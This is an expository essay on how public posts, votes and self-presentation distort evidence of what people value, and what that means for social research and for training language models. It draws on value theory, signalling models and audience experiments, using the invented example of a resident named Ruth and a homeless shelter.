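# Online self-presentation as evidence of what people value

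## From a person's values to a line of training text

Online self-presentation is how people use posts, comments and profiles to shape the way others see them. It matters to anyone who treats public posts as evidence of what their writers value. Social scientists do this when they infer a community's outlook from its discussions. Developers of language models do it less directly when they train models on very large bodies of text that include such posts, and some have used readers' votes to teach models which answers people prefer. In both cases, people wrote the posts where others could see them, on sites that reward some kinds of writing more than others.

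### Values and their neighbours

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that guides a person's choices across situations. In *Basic Human Values*, an overview of a widely used theory, Schwartz derives ten such goals from people's biological needs, the demands of social coordination, and the survival needs of groups. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

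| Value | What the person seeks | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
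| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who works single-mindedly for promotion (achievement) has less time for a friend who needs help (benevolence), but may well gain authority over others (power). *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) reports that researchers have found the same arrangement in more than 80 countries.

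The theory distinguishes people by how they rank their values. Almost everyone approves of kindness and safety, but people differ in which they give up when they cannot have both. Hanel and colleagues note that people in most countries rank benevolence first and power last. Nearly anyone could sincerely write a post praising kindness, so such a post reveals little about its author, and a post whose author gives something up for kindness reveals more. Authors also may not have their own ranking ready to report. Schwartz (2022) holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions until two values they cherish conflict.

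An invented case helps to separate values from several related concepts. Ruth lives two streets from an empty school that the town council wants to turn into a shelter for homeless people. Her values include the welfare of strangers (universalism) and a safe street (security). Her attitude is her evaluation of this particular shelter, which she favours on balance despite worrying about the location. When the council surveys residents and Ruth ticks "support", she gives a stated preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices, say from the fact that she has started looking at houses across town. Her considered values are the ones she would endorse after reflection, with no audience to please. Nobody can observe considered values directly, and everything else described here is at best evidence of them.

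Inferring people's values from their attitudes is unreliable even when they are candid. Hanel and colleagues describe how supporters of access to abortion appeal to freedom and opponents to the sanctity of life, and they note that people also invoke such values to justify a position they already hold. People can also use the same word to mean different things. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to think of situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to give the same example.

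### Writing for an audience

*The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959), is the classic account of how people behave in front of others. Goffman defined a performance as everything a person does on a given occasion that influences the other participants in any way. A performance need not involve deceit. Goffman called a performer sincere if he believes in the impression he fosters, and cynical if he does not believe in it and has no real concern with what his audience believes. He did think that people generally maintain a surface of agreement by hiding their own wants behind "values to which everyone present feels obliged to give lip service".

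Goffman also distinguished the expressions a person gives, mainly in words, from those the person gives off without apparent intent. On the Shetland island where he did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen to a visitor's compliments on her cooking while watching how eagerly he lifted his fork. Word choice and timing in an online post may reveal something unintended, but text lacks most of the involuntary evidence that people use to check each other's claims face to face.

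Psychologists turned this picture into a model with testable parts. *Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) defines its subject as the attempt to control the impressions others form of oneself, and uses "self-presentation" as a synonym. It splits this into two processes. Impression motivation is how much a person wants to control the impression. It rises when the impression bears on the person's goals, when those goals are valuable, and when the image others hold falls short of the image the person wants. It also rises strongly with publicity, meaning how likely others are to see an act and how many of them there are. Impression construction is the choice of what impression to make and how to make it. It depends on the person's self-concept, the identities the person wants or dreads, the person's role, the audience's values, and what the person thinks the audience already believes.

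Two of those five influences on construction, the self-concept and the desired identity, come from the person. Leary and Kowalski point to this in answering critics who complained that such models reduce social life to pretence. They say people mostly choose true things about themselves to display, because they doubt they could carry off a false image and because most have absorbed a rule against lying. They concede that people may exaggerate when they are unlikely to be found out. On this account, pseudonyms on a forum make exaggeration safer, because nobody can check a claim, but they also give people less reason to exaggerate, because there is less of a reputation to gain.

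Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, apply the model to online comments. They argue that the motive should be stronger there than in everyday conversation, because a single post can reach family, friends and colleagues and stays up until someone removes it.

A writer cannot see who will read her post, so she writes for an imagined audience, her mental picture of the people she is addressing, who may not be her actual readers. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) takes the term from the communication researcher Eden Litt. Context collapse is the merging of several audiences that a person would normally meet separately. Ruth might tell her sister that the shelter frightens her a little, ask the council's planner about lighting, and say nothing at work. Online, she has one text for all of them. She can write something none of them will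 mind, or write for one group and accept whatever the others think.

### How text and votes train a model

Posts can enter a language model's training at two points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The training objective is the same whether or not the writer meant what she wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of how a model behaves after this stage. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, answered in two tidy sentences.

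The second point is in that further training, where developers often use a reward model, also called a preference model, to score responses by how much people would prefer them. In the sequence Lambert describes, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

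People's judgments usually arrive as choices between two responses, while the later training needs a number for each response. The Bradley-Terry rule connects the two. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability that the judge chooses A is one half. It rises to about 0.73 if A is one point ahead and about 0.95 if A is three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the judge chose. This penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response is one point ahead and about 1.31 if it is one point behind.

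Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a response was preferred to the alternatives, not that it is good in absolute terms. The rule also doesn't account for the judge's reasons, so the score moves in the same direction whether someone picked a response because it was true or because it was flattering.

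### One post, four places where the signal can change

Ruth decides to post about the shelter on her town's Reddit page. Reddit is made up of topic-based communities where readers vote posts up or down. She writes, "Everyone deserves a roof. Ask yourself what kind of town you want to live in."

The signal can first change when the author decides what to write. Ruth believes both sentences she posted, but she left out her worry about the street. She might have mentioned it in an anonymous survey. The public-private gap is the difference between what people say when others can identify them and what they say when others cannot. This gap need not mislead a reader who knows about it. If everyone in town overstated their support by the same amount, the reader could subtract that amount. But if Ruth, her wholehearted neighbour and a third resident who privately opposes the shelter would all post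 the same two sentences, a reader could not tell them apart, even with knowledge of local habits. Losing distinctions that the reader cannot recover is called information loss, and formal models of speech give a precise measure of it.

The next change occurs because some people don't write at all. A neighbour who dislikes the plan and expects a scolding posts nothing, so his view is missing from the text. Vithanage and colleagues observed a similar reluctance when they showed 150 Australian undergraduates 20 tweets each. The students judged the claims false more often than true, yet they wrote relatively fewer comments disputing claims than endorsing them. The tweets made factual claims, and the students were not using their own accounts, so the result applies to values only by analogy.

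Then the platform rewards some posts over others. Readers give Ruth's post 200 net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while a longer post that weighs the shelter's benefits against its location gets four. More people see Ruth's post, and both writers learn something about what to write next time. Researchers can build this reward into their data without intending to. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained classifiers to detect the Schwartz values in posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit communities. They describe social media as giving "unadulterated access" to people's thoughts and opinions, but they dropped everything with fewer than ten upvotes to reduce noise from low-quality text. That rule would keep Ruth's post and remove the longer one. The rule is easier to defend in their study than it would be in others, because they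 study communities and say they don't directly measure members' wider backgrounds, and what a community upvotes is arguably part of what it values. Upvoted posts are weaker evidence of what the people who wrote there value, and weaker still for those who only read.

In the last step, a developer's software copies the page, and a quality filter (a rule or classifier) decides whether it is good enough for pretraining. If the post is kept, it may appear in the training data without Ruth's name or the thread around it. A developer who wants preference data can instead pair her post with a lower-scoring one and treat the votes as a judgment that hers is better.

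Dishonesty can enter only at the first of these places. Suppose that 100 residents are evenly split over the shelter and that everyone who posts is candid. Twenty supporters and ten opponents write posts, and ten of the supporters' posts and two of the opponents' get enough votes to be kept. The surviving posts are 83 per cent favourable, although only half the residents support the shelter. With an angrier set of regulars, the same process could tilt the text the other way.

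### Whether the private self is the true one

Describing a signal as changed assumes an original, and the natural candidate is the private self. Everyday practice supports this choice. When Goffman's crofter's wife wanted to know what one acquaintance "actually" thought of another, she watched his face while he watched the other talk and thought no one was observing him. The theory of values supports it too. Schwartz remarks that people with strongly ethnocentric peers find it hard to express universalism, which makes sense only if a person can hold a value without showing it. On this view, a public post is an imperfect measurement of private values, and the gap between public and private indicates the size of the error.

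The opposing view also draws on Goffman. He argued that the self an audience attributes to a performer is "a dramatic effect" of the whole scene and has no fixed location inside the person. He quoted the sociologist Robert Park, who held that the mask is our truer self in so far as it shows the role we are striving to live up to. Koo and colleagues adopt a version of this position. They used each person's chat histories to build a separate profile of Schwartz values for each relationship, and they treat no profile as more authentic than another. Among their 18 participants, the profiles matched unseen conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of chance, and the differences between profiles agreed with differences the participants had reported beforehand. So the variation is real, at least in this small group. Part of it may come from subject matter, since people talk to an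 adviser about their work and achievement comes up as a result.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, so by his definition a shift between audiences is a shift in expression, and Koo and colleagues accordingly call what they measure "demonstrated values". The remaining question is whether expressing values can change them over time. Goffman describes a married couple from a crofting background who took over the island's hotel and at first put on middle-class manners for the guests, despite their own ideas of how to live. Within four or five years they were becoming middle class themselves. Schwartz likewise finds that people typically come to attach more importance to values their circumstances let them pursue, and less to those their circumstances block. If people can come to hold values they at first only performed,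 an old post may describe its author better now than when she wrote it.

Removing the audience doesn't reveal considered values either, because they require reflection as well as privacy. People can be as thoughtless alone as in company, and expecting readers sometimes makes them think. Ruth kept her worry about the street to herself. If she would disown it on reflection, her post, though written partly for show, is closer to her considered values than the worry she left out.

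## Formal models of speaking to an audience

### When a reader can undo the distortion

Suppose each resident of Ruth's town has a private attitude to the shelter, v, on a scale where the average is 0, the variance is 1 and higher numbers mean more support. What the resident posts, s, is that attitude plus an adjustment for the audience, g:

s = v + g.

If everyone adds 2, a reader who knows this can subtract 2 and recover each v exactly, so no information is lost even though the public-private gap is large.

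Now suppose the adjustment varies from person to person, with the same average of 2, a variance of 1, and no relation to v. The reader can still subtract 2, but the result is v plus the resident's own departure from the average, which the reader cannot see. The variance of s is now 2 and its covariance with v is 1, so the correlation between post and attitude falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. If v and the adjustment are both normally distributed, the best guess for the private attitude of someone who posts at 4 is 1. But because the two variances are equal, she is as likely to be a firm supporter at 2 who makes the average adjustment as a neutral resident at 0 who adjusts by 4.

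Reading more of her posts doesn't solve this. Suppose mood and wording also add random noise with a variance of 1 to each post. One post then correlates with v at 0.58 and the average of ten posts at 0.69, but the correlation can't exceed 0.71 however many posts are averaged, because g is the same every time she addresses the same audience. Posts that are poor evidence about Ruth can still be good evidence about her town when averaged with those of many other residents. Individual departures from the average adjustment then cancel out, and a reader who knows that this average is 2 can correct for it to recover the town's average attitude.

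All of this assumes that g is unrelated to v. If the two have correlation r and equal variances, the correlation between post and attitude is √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and only 0.5 when r is −0.5. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which deals with predictions from behaviour that people can alter, covers the favourable case, in which ease of manipulating is correlated with the outcome being predicted, so the manipulation is itself a clue and can improve the prediction. The shelter looks more like the unfavourable case. Its opponents have further to move than its supporters, so the adjustment probably shrinks as support rises.

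### Inflation with a cost of lying

The arithmetic above takes g as given. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, explains where it comes from, using a signalling model, in which people choose what to say knowing that listeners will draw conclusions from it. Each speaker has a private position p on a numbered scale and a susceptibility k to what others think. The speaker picks the statement x that maximises

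k · e · E(p | x) − c(x, p).

E(p | x) is the average position that listeners attribute to someone who says x, and higher positions earn more esteem. The term e is the topic's sensitivity multiplied by the fraction of the natural audience that the speaker expects to learn of the statement. Both factors range from 0 to 1. The cost c is zero for a truthful statement and rises more and more steeply as the statement moves away from the truth. Braghieri interprets this cost as an aversion to lying or the discomfort of contradicting one's own beliefs.

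Listeners in the model interpret a statement x by correctly accounting for the mix of people who say x, so its meaning depends on what everyone tends to say. Braghieri uses the familiar example of a letter of recommendation, where literally positive words can count against the candidate.

Some illustrative numbers show how inflation sustains itself. Let positions run from 1 to 5, with nobody privately at 5. Everyone has k = 1, and e is 0.7. Overstating one's position costs 0.6 for one step, 1.5 for two and 2.5 for three. In one stable outcome, people at 1 say 1, and everyone else goes one step up, so that people at 2 say 3, people at 3 say 4 and people at 4 say 5. A resident who privately holds position 3 faces these choices:

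| Statement | Position listeners infer | Esteem | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

This resident does best by inflating her position by one step. She gains no false credit, because listeners infer her true position. If she spoke plainly, they would take her for a 2. If e were 0.5, a further step of esteem would be worth less than the 0.6 lost by exaggerating to gain it, and everyone could be candid. Braghieri proves more generally that nobody misreports below some threshold of e, and that above it some people do, always towards the more acceptable view.

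Everyone in this town has the same k, so a reader can decode every statement. Decodable inflation is somewhat fragile because it depends on listeners assuming the worst about anyone who says something nobody normally says (here, 2). Braghieri notes that the outcome fails a standard test of whether such assumptions are plausible, unless part of the audience takes statements at face value.

The result changes if susceptibility varies. Some residents don't care what the neighbours think and say 3 when they mean 3. Where others are still inflating, a 3 may also come from someone at 2 who cares a good deal. Braghieri proves that when susceptibility ranges from zero upwards among people of every opinion, any misreporting destroys some information. He calls this scrambling, and distinguishes it from pooling, in which people with different views make the same respectable statement. Ruth, her wholehearted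 neighbour and the private opponent would be pooling, since they would all post the same two sentences. Pooling can happen even when everyone cares equally about image, for instance because people at the top of the scale can't go any higher.

The difference between pooling and scrambling matters to anyone who ranks authors by how strongly they express a value. Pooling can create ties in the ranking but never reverses it, because in Braghieri's model someone with a higher private position says something at least as high. Scrambling can reverse it, placing a lukewarm resident who worries about her reputation above a committed one who doesn't.

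Braghieri measures information by the statistician David Blackwell's strict standard. One source is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her goals and prior beliefs, does at least as well with it. A loss of information about attitudes, by this standard, is also a loss of information about anything that attitudes help to predict, such as private behaviour, provided that the thing predicted has no separate connection with susceptibility. Someone who reads posts about the shelter to learn about universalism therefore faces this loss as well as the ordinary uncertainty of inferring a value from an attitude.

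Performing for an audience can also make what people say more informative. People use words differently even in private, so a blunt supporter and an effusive sceptic might both call the shelter "a decent idea" on an anonymous form. If the supporter cares more about appearances and calls it "a great idea" in public, the two become easier to tell apart. Braghieri shows that this can happen when people differ in how they use language. Theory alone does not settle the size or even the direction of the effect, so he measured it among college students.

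### More readers, less information

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in their natural actions and their gaming ability. A person's natural action is what she would do if she had no interest in sending a signal, and her gaming ability determines how easily she can push that action upwards. As the stakes of signaling rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

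The simple linear version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) makes this easy to calculate. There, the observed action is

natural action + m · β · gaming ability,

where β is how strongly the reward depends on the action and m is how easy the action is to manipulate. The worked example about the shelter is the case where mβ is 1. If the two traits are independent and each has variance 1, the correlations are as follows.

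| Strength of incentive, mβ | Correlation with natural action | Correlation with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In the last row, a post is mainly evidence of skill at posting, or of willingness to use that skill. A reader who knows this can use the post to learn about skill, but it is poor evidence of values, and it becomes poorer as the audience grows. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If Ruth's three nearest neighbours learn something from her comments in a group chat, they will learn less once the whole town can read the chat, because she will write differently.

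Frankel and Kartik also ask how someone should use such data to reward people. In their illustration, an analyst who collects data before anyone has a reason to game it finds that each extra unit of the observed action predicts one extra unit of the trait. She rewards people accordingly, they respond, and she re-estimates until the figure settles at 0.7. They prove that she would do better by committing to a smaller weight, perhaps 0.6, even though the data would then justify about 0.75. The smaller weight ignores some of the apparent signal, but it reduces gaming enough to outweigh the loss. A platform that decides how much reach a post earns can use this method. It is of little use to a researcher who studies the posts afterwards, because the people who wrote them were responding to the platform's rewards, not the researcher's.

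*Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou 2020) applies similar reasoning to a whole society. Each person in the model chooses a contribution to a public good equal to the sum of her own motivation, her estimate of how worthwhile the good is, and an image term μ · x · ξ. Here μ is how much she cares about her image, x is how visible individual contributions are, and ξ is how much one more unit of contribution raises other people's opinion of her motivation.

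Observers know that some people are chasing esteem, so they discount what they see, and ξ falls as visibility rises. If everyone has the same information about the good, and motivation and image concern each have variance 1, Ali and Bénabou's formula reduces to

ξ = 1 / (1 + x²ξ²).

When x = 2, ξ is 0.5, the image term has a variance of 1, and contributions correlate with motivation at 0.71, as in the shelter example. When x = 10, ξ is 0.2 and the correlation falls to 0.45. This fivefold increase in visibility only doubles the standard deviation of the image term, because discounting by observers weakens the temptation to perform, but it still makes contributions considerably weaker evidence of motivation.

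Visibility raises the average contribution in this model and also makes contributions more varied, because some people respond to it much more strongly than others. Pooling, in which people with different views say the same thing, produces uniformity instead. A forum where everyone agrees and one full of extravagant disagreement could therefore both be poor evidence of what members think.

Averaging over many people worked for the reader of Ruth's town only because that reader knew the average adjustment. In Ali and Bénabou's model, the average concern for image also shifts unpredictably, so a lawmaker who sees contributions rise can't tell whether people have come to value the public good more or to fear disapproval more. Greater visibility makes this harder to tell, and what people do (the descriptive norm) becomes a worse guide to what they think is right (the prescriptive norm). Reading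 more posts would not resolve this, because the same unknown shift affects all of them. Independent evidence would help, and in the model a lawmaker with a good private source of information loses less.

Publicity also has benefits, because people contribute more to things that everyone needs when they are watched. But Ali and Bénabou conclude that even a benevolent authority able to publicise behaviour for free should leave people some privacy. They model contributions of time, effort or money, and writing a post usually requires much less. This ought to make it easier to exaggerate in posts, though it may also lead readers to think less of those who write them.

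### Wanting to seem kind, honest or both

The speakers in these models all want to appear further along a single scale. Real speakers often want to look like a certain sort of person, which may call for a milder or harsher statement. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model this with a scene in which Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how good it was. She thinks it deserves q hearts, from zero to three, and must choose a remark w.

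The model builds up in layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who starts with no idea of the poem's quality and updates on the plain meaning of the words. Next is a simple speaker, who chooses remarks with that listener in mind and cares about two things, being informative (with weight φ) and being kind (with weight 1 − φ). Bob is a more thoughtful listener. He doesn't know q or φ, and he infers both from the remark by Bayes' rule:

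P(q, φ | w) ∝ P(w | q, φ) · P(q) · P(φ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(w | q, φ) is the simple speaker's chance of saying w. If Ann says "amazing", Bob can't be sure whether the poem was good or Ann was being nice. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly confident that it was bad and that she wasn't trying to be kind.

Ann anticipates all this. Her remark has three sorts of value to her:

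- Informational utility is ln P(q | w), the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to her true opinion after hearing the remark.
- Social utility is the number of hearts Bob will expect his poem to deserve after hearing it, which stands in for how good he will feel.
- Presentational utility is ln P(φ | w), the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to the particular mix of honesty and kindness she wants him to see in her.

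Her total utility is a weighted sum, minus a cost C(w) that is higher for longer remarks:

U(w) = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C(w).

She then chooses each remark with probability

P(w) ∝ exp(α · U(w)).

The number α sets how reliably she picks the remark with the highest utility. When α is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she nearly always picks that remark. With only two remarks available, this is the Bradley-Terry rule again, with α · U as the score.

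In the model, what Ann says depends heavily on the impression she wants to give. She gushes if she wants to look kind, but favours blunt criticism such as "it was terrible" if she wants to look honest, because such a remark can't be mistaken for kindness. The model favours hedged remarks such as "it wasn't terrible" only when she wants to look both honest and kind, since they rule out the worst reading without committing her to much.

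To test the model, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Each read 12 scenarios, one for every combination of four true ratings and three goals: to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. They picked what the speaker would say from two menus, one offering "It was" or "It wasn't" and the other "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The instructions never mentioned making an impression. The responses supported the hypothesis, which Yoon and colleagues had preregistered along with the analysis. When the work was bad, participants chose more negated remarks for a speaker who wanted to be both kind and informative than for one who had either goal alone.

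They then compared the full model with versions that lacked one or two of the utilities.

| Utilities in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.97 | – |
| Informational and presentational | 0.96 | −11.14 |
| Informational and social | 0.92 | −25.06 |
| Informational only | 0.83 | −274.89 |
| Any version without informational utility | 0.22 to 0.23 | −864 to −886 |

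A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two models, and it penalises unnecessary flexibility. The data were more than 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the best reduced model. The near tie in variance explained is less informative, because participants almost never chose some of the remarks, and predicting those zeros raises the variance any model explains. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for calling truly bad work "not terrible" or "not bad".

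The fitted weight on presentational utility was the largest of the three in every condition, at 0.62 when the goal was to be informative, 0.44 when it was to be kind and 0.54 when it was to be both. Two of the utilities are logarithms of probabilities and the third is a count of hearts, so the weights are not shares of a common quantity. For that reason, and because participants chose from eight remarks on behalf of a fictional speaker, the weights don't imply that half of what people say is for show. The experiment does give good evidence that people's sense of what to say includes a concern for how the speaker will look. Researchers have since fitted the same model to language models' replies.

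A rude or unpopular forum post may be less candid than it looks, because its author may be trying to appear honest. In this model, a speaker who wants to appear informative is more negative than one who simply is informative, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that a group could become overly critical because its members are trying to look honest. In a community that admires plain speaking, Ruth might express her worry about the street more strongly than she feels it.

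### Goals and the way people pursue them

Yoon and colleagues could estimate a weight for self-presentation because they assumed that speakers choose what to say more or less sensibly, according to a stated formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which encodes her goals, and a planner, which turns any set of goals into behaviour and contains all her rationality, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, but they generously assume that he knows what the person would do in every situation.

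Even then, any goals at all fit the behaviour. The proof takes one line: for whatever reward function one likes, there is a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Applied to Ruth, this means that an observer who knows everything she would ever do could still describe her in any of these ways:

- She has no goals, and just does what she does.
- At every moment, her only goal is to perform the very act she performs.
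- At every moment, her only goal is to avoid that act, and she always chooses the worst option by her own lights.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these accounts, though nobody would believe them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Adding one short step to any explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour gives a program that generates the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each of the three absurd accounts consists of that program plus a line or two, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible account needs more detail, such as how strong each of her biases is and where it operates. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible account from one in which she wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want and pursues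 it exactly backwards, because reversing both parts takes hardly any extra code.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the proofs require a language in which operations such as reversing a planner are short. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail about human biases such an account must contain and how many attempts to derive one have failed. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People read one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that did not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions.

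One of their examples is close to the problem of self-presentation. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand, judging by his manner. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

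Ruth may have written her post because she values equality or because she values being seen to value it. Both accounts predict the same words as long as the only evidence is what she writes under her own name. Even an anonymous council ballot on the shelter may not settle which is right, because a defender of either account can keep the goal and change the planner. A vote for the shelter would seem to support the first account, but a defender of the second can reply that she has a lifelong habit of acting as though someone were looking, and that impression management has become automatic. If she votes against it, a defender of the first can say that she does value equality but gives in to fear when nobody can hold her to her principles.

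The choice between the accounts matters to someone who tries to help Ruth on the basis of her goals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that applies Armstrong and Mindermann's result, contrasts such choices with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. If Ruth values equality, the helper should get the shelter built, whether or not anyone finds out that she supported it. If she values being seen to value equality, a public letter of thanks would be enough, even without a shelter.

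Separating Ruth's concern for her audience from her concern for equality takes at least three assumptions. First, she must know when she is being watched. Otherwise, an observer can't use her private acts to learn what she does for an audience. Second, she must pursue her goals in roughly the same way in public and in private, which rules out automatic habits and lapses of willpower in private. Third, her goals must stay the same when the audience leaves. If all three assumptions hold, a difference between her public and private choices measures her concern for an audience, and what she gives up in private for the sake of equality is evidence that she values it. Goffman's account of the self would lead a reader to doubt the third assumption.

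With more specific assumptions, an observer may not need a private act. In the notation of the shelter example, suppose Ruth posts v + g to one audience and v + 2g to another, because pressure from the second is exactly twice as strong. Doubling the first post and subtracting the second gives v. But the observer needs to know that the pressure is exactly twice as strong, and can't learn this from her posts alone.

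Another possibility is to look for audiences whose opinion of her she can't improve. In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg model the wish to make an impression as a wish to close the gap between what an observer will believe about a person and what that person wants the observer to believe. If the observer already believes it, or won't change his mind, the person gains nothing by performing. They had 99 people play a game in which delivering an item for a computer-controlled character made them late for a meeting. Participants delivered it about 50 per cent of the time when the character already trusted them, and 77 per cent when trust was low. They delivered it 79 per cent of the time for characters who changed their minds easily, and 63 per cent for characters who never did. They also chose to be on time more often when the character was absent.

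This pattern fits a mixture of motives. It is hard to explain if people care only about the other person's welfare, since the item was worth the same to a trusting character as to a suspicious one. However, Btesh and colleagues had not registered their predictions in advance, and participants' pay didn't depend on their choices, so being late had no consequences for them outside the game.

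## Experiments that change who is watching

Someone who only reads Ruth's posts can't tell how much of what she writes is for her readers. An experimenter can estimate an audience's average effect on people's answers by asking two randomly assigned groups the same questions and telling only one group that others will see its answers. Random assignment makes the groups' private views roughly alike, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the audience. This method estimates the average gap between public and private answers, but not the gap for any one person, because each person answers under only one condition.

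### The same statements, with and without an audience

Braghieri tested his signalling model this way in November 2019 on undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student first decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give anonymously to the American Association of University Women, which helps women who have experienced sexual harassment in higher education. The student then saw one of two screens. On the private screen, students read that about 200 fellow students would see only aggregate results, and that nobody, including the researchers, would link the answers to a name. On the public screen, they read that those fellow students would see each person's answers, and that there was no need to type a name because the laboratory's system already had it. Students who saw the public screen could easily conclude that their names would be shared with their answers,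 although Braghieri removed the names.

Participants then rated 15 statements on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Ten dealt with sensitive subjects such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and trigger warnings. An earlier survey had established which side of each was more acceptable on campus. The other five were placebos on subjects such as import tariffs, where neither side carried much stigma.

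In the 2021 version of his paper, Braghieri reports that the public group's answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable side, or about half a point on the slider. That is a quarter of the gap between the private answers of students who called themselves liberal and those of everyone else. The public and private groups did not differ on the placebos. Braghieri also asked students to write in their own words whether it was acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. About 30 per cent of the private group clearly said yes, and the share was around 10 percentage points higher in the public group. An answer containing the phrase "freedom of speech" was five times as likely to come from the private group as from the public group.

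The version published in 2024 adds 551 students at Santa Barbara in 2022 and 828 at the University of California, San Diego in 2023, for a total of 1,699. In the San Diego wave, which Braghieri registered as *PC 3* (2023), the public screen showed the student's first and last name. With more data, the shift roughly halved. In the appendix, Braghieri drops the eight sensitive statements common to all waves one at a time, and the shift stays between 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.07. Answers to all eight statements moved towards the acceptable side, by about 0.2 points on average, but only the statement on racial microaggressions showed a clear shift on its own.

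The average shift was small, but some students moved more than others. In the first wave, moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals, so the distance between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary from Braghieri's own university, Bocconi, describes a similar pattern in the published results, where independents and Republicans moved more than Democrats. This doesn't seem to be because many Democrats already chose the extreme answer and had no room to move. If it were, the difference between the parties' shifts should have been largest on the statements where most Democrats were at the extreme, but in the San Diego data it tended to be smaller there. The pattern matches the unfavourable case in the shelter example, where the people furthest from the acceptable view adjust the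 most.

The public answers still usually showed which way even San Diego's independents and Republicans leaned, but overstated how strongly. On seven of the eight statements, the group's average private answer was already on the acceptable side of the midpoint.

### How much a listener loses

A listener who knows how students distort their answers can allow for the average shift. To find out what such a listener still loses, Braghieri used mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer x and a trait t, it is

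I = Σ p(x, t) · log₂ [p(x, t) / (p(x) · p(t))],

where p stands for probability and the sum runs over every combination of answer and trait. The result is in bits. It is zero if the answer is unrelated to the trait, and one bit if the answer settles a question that was previously a coin toss.

Suppose half the students in a class are liberal, and that in private 80 per cent of the liberals and 30 per cent of the others agree with some statement. A student's answer provides 0.191 bits of information about whether the student is liberal. In public, the liberals answer as before, but one in ten of the others switches to agreeing, so 40 per cent of them now agree. The answer now provides 0.125 bits, 35 per cent less. Someone who guesses each student's politics from the answer would be right 70 per cent of the time in public, compared with 75 per cent in private. A large percentage loss of information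 can come from a few people changing their answers, and may make only a modest difference to how often a reader guesses correctly.

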